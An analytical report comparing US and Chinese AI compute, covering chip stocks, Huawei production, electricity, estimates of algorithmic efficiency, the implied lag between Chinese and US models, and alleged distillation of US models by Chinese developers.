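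The often-quoted 74 percent US share of world compute is based on where chips are located. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, likewise reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025. Epoch AI measured ownership instead and found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

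The location and ownership of chips do not show who benefits from them. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and a US agency began mapping this practice after K3's release, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). US data centres also run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

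Smuggling is the largest known source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That puts China's total at about 2 million, or between 1.6 and 2.9 million across the range. If the US advantage is 8 to 1 at the median, it could be as high as 10 to 1 or as low as 5.5 to 1.

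### Yearly additions and spending

New chips soon make up most of the world's AI compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the compute in place at the end of any year is less than a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that quarterly chip sales have grown somewhat more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, but even at that rate a country that stopped buying chips would quickly fall behind.

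The US share of new compute is rising. Epoch AI put it at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that China's supply of Nvidia compute was running short both at home and through rentals abroad.

US companies also plan to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of $162 billion each. In December 2025 McGuire calculated that US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027.

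This is not independent evidence of a larger US advantage. McGuire, who supports export controls, believes Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy enough chips. If more chips became available, they might spend much more. A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in the two countries, since a Chinese company may pay less for electricity but far more for a smuggled Nvidia server.

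### Huawei's output

China makes only a small part of the compute it uses. In 2024 Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Blablová and Rahman. McGuire estimated Huawei's later output under two sets of assumptions, the first of which already used the highest public estimate for 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
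|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, middle case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its production doubles, because Nvidia is making more chips and each new generation is much faster. McGuire used the companies' advertised specifications, which probably favours Huawei. He also left out other chipmakers, but including them would hardly help China. He estimates that Google's chips would have added 34 percent to Nvidia's compute in 2025, while chips from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, would have added at most about 12 percent to Huawei's.

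Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of stricter controls, cites a later but similar estimate from the Institute for Progress. It forecasts that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of US production of 6.89 million. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Huawei's production would add at most 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 20 percent, to the roughly 2 million China had at the end of 2025. The world's stock may more than triple in the same year, so China has to keep getting chips from Nvidia to keep the national ratio anywhere near 8 to 1.

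By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us", as quoted by Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and it can argue that export controls are pointless if Huawei is about to catch up. There was some truth in his claim, since the gap between the best US and Chinese chips shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. But the companies' plans imply that the gap will widen again. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027, by the measure used in US export rules.

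### Lithography, yield and memory

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and China cannot buy. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, uses older machines and builds up fine patterns through several exposures. It has reached the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing this way, which Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020.

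SMIC also has to discard a larger share of its chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is less than 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC. At those yields, SMIC would need at least 1.8 times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips of the same size.

Better yields might not raise Huawei's output much while memory is scarce. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, and the US restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processors in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the memory for the rest. Huawei's sales are also weaker evidence of China's manufacturing capacity than they seem, because many of the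 processors may have come from the nearly three million that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Chinese developers also need chips that work reliably in large groups. Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, dates from 2019, 12 years after Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation. In response, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

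Training is a harder test of chips than inference because thousands of them must work in sync for weeks, and one failure can interrupt them all. For inference, a developer can divide requests among many small groups of chips, so a fault affects only one group. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had trouble training on Ascend chips, but such reports are hard to check. That July, Blablová and Rahman treated a contrary claim, that DeepSeek had trained its next reasoning model on the Ascend 910B, as an unconfirmed rumour.

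DeepSeek has since shown that Ascend chips can handle commercial inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

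Users would find that service fast, but caching helped, because the system did not have to reprocess most of the input. DeepSeek chose the two-hour period, and speed alone does not show how many chips the service needed or what they cost to run. The release of the code in December 2026 is more useful evidence, because other companies can now test the system on their own Ascend chips. The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwells, so DeepSeek has not committed itself to Ascend.

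The next test is training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, a report for the trade publication DigiTimes, says that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training V5. Huawei can probably supply enough chips for one such run. V4 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a 910C ran at 20 percent of its peak speed, roughly what V3 achieved on H800s, the number of chips needed to repeat that training in 90 days would be:

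9.7 × 10²⁴ / (0.2 × 7.52 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8,300

That is about 2 percent of the 400,000 chips in McGuire's middle case for 2025. The estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs, and V5 may be much larger than V4. Still, it suggests that software and reliability are bigger obstacles than chip supply for a single model of V4's size. If DeepSeek succeeds, it will show that Huawei's chips can train a strong model, but Huawei would still be making far too few chips to supply the whole country.

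### How each country divides its compute

The US total is divided among several competing companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China has 10 percent and pooled all of it in a single project, that project would have about two-thirds as much compute as Google and at least as much as OpenAI. This comparison is rough because the shares come from different dates. CSIS similarly argues that China needs one developer with enough chips and does not need to match the US total.

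Blablová and Rahman note, however, that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips and use many of them for inference, so a national project to pool them would have to take compute from companies with customers to serve. Many of the chips also differ in type and location. China launched a national network to share computing power in 2022, but CSIS acknowledges that training one model across distant data centres would require technical breakthroughs.

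Even without pooling, it is unclear how much the ratio between developers differs from the national one. Parrack estimates a ratio of 3.5 to 1 for one pair of developers, much lower than his national ratio of 9 to 1, whereas the Institute for Progress estimates a wider gap between the five largest developers than between the two countries. Both could be right if the best-supplied Chinese company has far more chips than its domestic rivals. DeepSeek's small share suggests that the ratio depends heavily on which Chinese developer is compared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats Chinese customers as one group, so its ownership estimates don't provide a ratio between individual developers.

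Developers also differ in how they use their chips. Much of the leading US companies' compute serves customers, and only the rest is available for research and training. If a US developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one but uses 20 percent of it for research, while the Chinese developer uses 50 percent, the US advantage in research compute is only 4 to 1. But serving customers also brings in money for more chips, so a developer that neglects it may have less to spend on research later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips.

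### Moonshot's shortage after K3

Taboga reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch, which shows how a lack of inference compute can keep a developer from taking new customers. When arithmetic speed is the limit, the same chips can generate less than a third as many tokens with K3 as with K2, and K3 also uses more tokens than most models. Moonshot therefore needed more compute for each customer just as more customers were arriving.

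A shortage like this costs a developer revenue that could have paid for more chips, and forces it to choose between serving users and running experiments. K3's open weights still help it spread, because other companies can host it, but those companies then earn much of the money.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and a B300 has 0.288 terabytes of memory, so each copy needs at least five chips. The whole rental could hold about 50 copies at most, with little memory left for users' conversations.

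One start-up's shortage does not prove that all of China is short of compute, and demand also exceeds supply in the US, where McGuire observes that Nvidia can barely keep up with its customers. But Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is their main constraint. Judging by K3, this constraint can limit how many people a Chinese developer serves before it prevents the developer from training a strong model.

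### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electricity. Its generating capacity is several times that of the United States, according to Adamson, Khan and colleagues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain American data centres, although US projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

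Plentiful electricity partly makes up for Huawei's less advanced chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, a 910C uses about twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's B200. Chinese data centre operators can accept that if power is cheap and available, but an American operator waiting for a grid connection has a strong reason to get the most computing from each watt.

For now, though, China has too few chips for electricity to matter much. If its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, at 700 watts each, they would draw 1.4 gigawatts at full power. Even if less efficient chips and cooling tripled that, the total would be about 4 gigawatts, and individual American data centres are already reaching one gigawatt. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if it could import or make several times as many chips, because it could probably power them sooner than US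 companies.

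## Whether algorithmic efficiency can replace compute

Better methods are the usual explanation for how Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with so much less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites the debate over DeepSeek's quick catch-up with o1 as one that depends on how fast AI software improves.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it puts chips and methods on one scale. Efficiency is measured relative to an older method. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the old one achieved with 6 × 10²⁴, its efficiency is six, and adopting it raises effective compute as much as using six times as many chips. By this measure, a developer can replace compute with efficiency, but doing so closes the gap with a rival only if the rival lacks the same methods or gains less from them.

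### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in training compute explains, and attribute the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital.

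*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) was long the source of the standard estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains. It analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Epoch AI fitted dozens of statistical models to the data, and their estimates varied widely. The eight-month figure covers only pre-training, and the data end before the first reasoning models.

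Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Compute and methods have improved together, which makes them hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was:

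e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year over the period. Better methods account for 0.30 of that, a little over half.

The sixfold figure is rough. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, though it has no obvious interest in a high or low number.

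*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours limits on AI development. It fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and found that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measure is more relevant to a follower because it tracks the least compute needed to match a capability that someone else has already reached. It also includes post-training. But a small model trained on a stronger model's outputs looks very efficient on this measure, because the compute that went into the stronger model isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for that reason.

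Other estimates are close to the 2024 one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year and with a threefold gain that *The Price of Progress* derived from falling prices. The similarity is weak confirmation, since the threefold figure is about running models and the others are about training them.

All of these figures count gains from better training data as gains from better methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains a large part of the gain, though it relies on experience rather than detailed evidence. If that is right, much of the gain may be hard for a follower to copy. Rivals can copy a published design within months, as DeepSeek's imitators have done, but developers seldom publish their training data.

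### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to reproduce by experiment the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study's halving time implies.

They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier kind of language model. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and combining the gains claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress. Even with published estimates for improvements they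 could not test, such as mixture-of-experts and better data, the total factor stayed under 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP:

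| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year |

The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion for each token. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in its historical data and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the bias towards large scale as proven, which experiments this small cannot support, but they did directly measure a widening gap between LSTMs and transformers.

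Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new methods than small developers have. This is true of a university group with one server, but the difference matters less between DeepSeek and a US company, because both train at scales where the big gains are available. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows steadily between those points, a developer training with 10²⁴ FLOP still gets a factor of about 3.1. Its tenfold gap in compute with a developer at 10²⁵ FLOP then becomes a 13-fold gap in effective compute.

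Some of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency may be a by-product of larger training runs, and developers in a country whose compute stopped growing would miss those gains. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers would appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over LSTMs even if nobody invented anything, because the transformers' advantage grows with size.

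Davidson expects this effect to be small when companies compare one year's methods with the previous year's. In his example, the company's new model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. Testing both sets of methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the gain to 2.5-fold. These numbers are invented too, and Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the real ones.

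### The access effect and the performance effect

When a more efficient method becomes public, developers with small and large budgets can both benefit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model over time.

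Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower with 10²⁵, and both adopt methods that are six times as efficient. Their training runs are now equivalent to 6 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. The follower is much closer to the leader's earlier position, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. Sceptics and defenders of the compute argument can therefore both cite the same release as evidence, as they did with R1.

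Pilz and colleagues set out conditions that determine which effect dominates. The access effect matters more where performance has an upper limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. Similarly, even small models now come close to the best at competition mathematics. Access also spreads faster when the leader publishes its model's parameters, because others can then avoid the cost of training.

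The performance effect matters more when the leader keeps increasing its spending faster than others or keeps its best methods secret. It also matters more where a slightly better model wins most of the reward, as in trading or a lawsuit. Economies of scale may also let a leader keep its customers after it loses its technical advantage.

US developers have been spending more and publishing less, which favours the performance effect. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs, so the leaders can adopt Chinese improvements more easily than Chinese developers can adopt theirs. Performance ceilings favour the follower, because last year's model may be good enough for much everyday work, and then the leader's extra performance has little value to the customer.

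### The lag that a compute gap implies

If both sides use equally good methods, the compute ratio can be turned into a time. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by the size of the gap:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute)

With a tenfold gap, constant compute and methods that improve sixfold a year:

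ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If the follower's compute also triples every year, its effective compute grows 18-fold and the lag shrinks:

ln 10 / ln 18 ≈ 0.80 years, or about 10 months

The same calculation can convert a lag into a compute ratio. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, which at 18-fold annual growth implies a compute ratio of only 18^(7/12), or about 5.

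The answer is very sensitive to the rate at which methods improve:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with a tenfold gap, constant compute | Lag with a tenfold gap, compute tripling yearly | Ratio implied by a 7-month lag, compute tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 37 months | 15 months | 3 |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 27 months | 13 months | 3.5 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 10 months | 5 |
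| 16-fold (MIRI's low figure) | 10 months | 7 months | 10 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's high figure) | 7 months | 5 months | 21 |

The constant-compute column shows how long it takes to reach the leader's current level. If the leader keeps adding chips in the meantime, each later gap takes longer to close.

At 18-fold growth, Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 for a pair of developers would produce a lag of five months, and a national ratio of 8 to 1 would produce a lag of nearly nine. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind and DeepSeek V4 about nine. The efficiency rate is so uncertain that this close match is partly luck. Still, ordinary progress shared by both sides would be enough to explain lags of this length, even if Chinese developers' methods were no better than American ones.

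Assuming equal methods probably understates the follower's lag. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, six months is a factor of 2.4. That would turn a tenfold gap in compute into a 24-fold gap in effective compute and raise the predicted lag from 10 months to 13.

Some lags are shorter than any plausible compute ratio would imply. R1 trailed the US frontier by at most about four months, which at 18-fold annual growth implies a compute ratio under 3. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. The stage that turned V3 into R1 cost very little, which suggests that richer developers had not yet had time to put their larger budgets into it. A new technique can reduce the advantage of a larger budget until richer developers scale it up.

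The national ratio can also overstate the gap in compute for a single training run, because US developers use much of their compute to serve customers. The follower knows from the leader's releases what is possible and can skip some of the failed experiments. If the follower trains on the leader's outputs, its model also benefits from compute that its own FLOP count leaves out. The length of the lag cannot show how much each factor contributed.

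### Whether finding better methods takes compute

A follower that depends on the leader's published methods stops gaining when the leader stops publishing. It then has to find its own methods, which takes compute because researchers test ideas by training models.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute this had taken. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in pre-training that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek V3. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP of every model trained for it, and noted the speed of the hardware. Set against V3's main training run, most of the totals are small:

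| Innovation | FLOP in the published experiments | Share of V3's main run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| Bias method for balancing experts (DeepSeek, 2024) | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek's expert design (2024) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta, 2024) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12% |

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short time.

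Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it. This weakens the case for trying to slow AI by limiting chips alone. Barnett, who wants to slow AI, suggests combining limits on chips with legal ones.

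DeepSeek's record fits his conclusion. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, and the published experiments for those five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. At the speed V3's chips achieved in training, that is roughly 440,000 chip-hours, or nine days on the cluster that trained V3.

Barnett's totals understate the compute that researchers used, because papers mostly report the experiments that worked. The totals leave out failed ideas, earlier research and most of the later testing at full scale, so he calls them a lower bound. Researchers could still have needed less compute than the totals show, since people who are short of chips run smaller experiments and give up on weak ideas sooner. The study also covers only published work on pre-training. US companies with far more compute may be finding methods that take much larger experiments to discover,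 and keeping them secret.

Experiments are also getting more expensive. In Barnett's data, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold, while chip performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A small laboratory could not afford that, but China, which had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could run many such projects at once.

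Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a method's advantage grows with scale, a small experiment can make the method look unimportant or even harmful. The resources used for the original papers do not reflect this problem. The transformer is the best example for both sides. Google's researchers developed it on a single machine with eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it is worth more than all later improvements combined. But most of that value appeared only when developers trained much larger models. A researcher with few chips can invent such a method but may not be able to tell that it is the one to scale up.

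Some forecasters put much more weight on compute than Barnett's data would suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on both researchers and their compute:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With equal staff and a tenth of the research compute, a developer would progress at 10^(−0.45), or about 35 percent, of its rival's speed. If the rival's methods improved sixfold a year, the smaller developer's would improve 1.9-fold. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much research labour as its rival. But the exponents are modelling assumptions, and the formula leaves out what developers learn from each other. DeepSeek, for example, relied heavily on published research for V3.

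### Anthropic's figures on its own training runs

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study that first measured the scaling laws and are now co-founders of Anthropic, played down the importance of the size of training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models as part of a debate with OpenAI about how to slow AI development safely.

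机器之心's Chinese report on the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives Kaplan's main statements about compute. He says that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a developer might even stay at the frontier in future without a single run exceeding that amount. But he says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

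The company's numbers show why the size of the pre-training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pre-training loss, 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 140.5. The score rose more between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, from 127 to 149, while the loss barely moved, from 0.904 to 0.902. Reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss does not measure, probably produced most of these gains.

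Post-training also takes compute, so a developer that improves a model without better pre-training still needs chips. Some of the cost also moves from training to inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, but made inference much more expensive. This is a poor trade for a developer as short of inference compute as Moonshot.

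Others also credit methods with most of the recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent, and the figures from Ho and colleagues imply a little over half. If so, compute still accounts for a large part, and it also contributes through the experiments that produce the methods. The first premise of the compute argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. More compute helps, but the FLOP count of the final run is now a weak indicator of which model is better.

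The 10²⁶ figure applies only to "most" models, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. The figure also fits an earlier note in Willison (2025) that Anthropic did not regard Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

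Anthropic's disclosure that its models need less compute than outsiders believed does not help its campaign for export controls, but it does support the company's proposal that lawmakers lower the threshold at which safety rules apply from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers but concedes that the company cannot see their data.

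If the figure is right, the gap between individual training runs is smaller than many people assumed. DeepSeek V4 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A Claude model just under the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would have used about ten times as much, and one well under it perhaps three or four times as much. That would help explain why Chinese models trail by months rather than years.

It also means that China has enough chips for such a run. At the speed that V3's chips achieved, the number needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days is:

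10²⁶ / (3.4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 38,000

That is about 2 percent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, though few Chinese companies could gather that many in one place.

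## Learning from US models by distillation

US companies and officials allege that Chinese developers have trained on millions of answers from Claude, GPT and other American models without permission. If so, part of the Chinese developers' apparent efficiency comes from the computing power American companies used to train those models.

### How distillation works

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed distillation in 2015, according to Quanta Magazine. Training at the time treated all wrong answers as equally bad. Hinton's team had a small "student" model imitate the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to every possible answer. For a language model, the student minimises:

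loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w, where p(w) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(w) is the student's. If the teacher gives "happy" 50 percent, "glad" 40 percent and "purple" almost nothing, the student learns that "glad" was almost as likely as "happy".

Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders therefore can't distil in this strict sense. Instead, they collect text from the teacher and train the student to predict it.

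The text used for distillation may consist only of answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

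A student model can learn more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone, because the reasoning shows a method. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 1 percent before training, 3 percent after training on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On harder competition problems, training on reasoning raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

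A teacher model can also grade the student model's own answers, as Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) describe in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. The student learns from the grades through reinforcement learning, which is useful for tasks with no single correct answer, such as essays.

US developers routinely distil their own largest models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and even the US agencies that accuse China call distillation a valid training method. The dispute is over permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

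### The allegations and the replies

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek says it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. By 2024, however, the web contained plenty of text that ChatGPT had written, so DeepSeek could have trained on some of it unintentionally.

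On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. As its main evidence, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

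Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the accounts to the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

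Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. The company had a motive to publicise them, since it supports export controls and competes with the developers it accused. But Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

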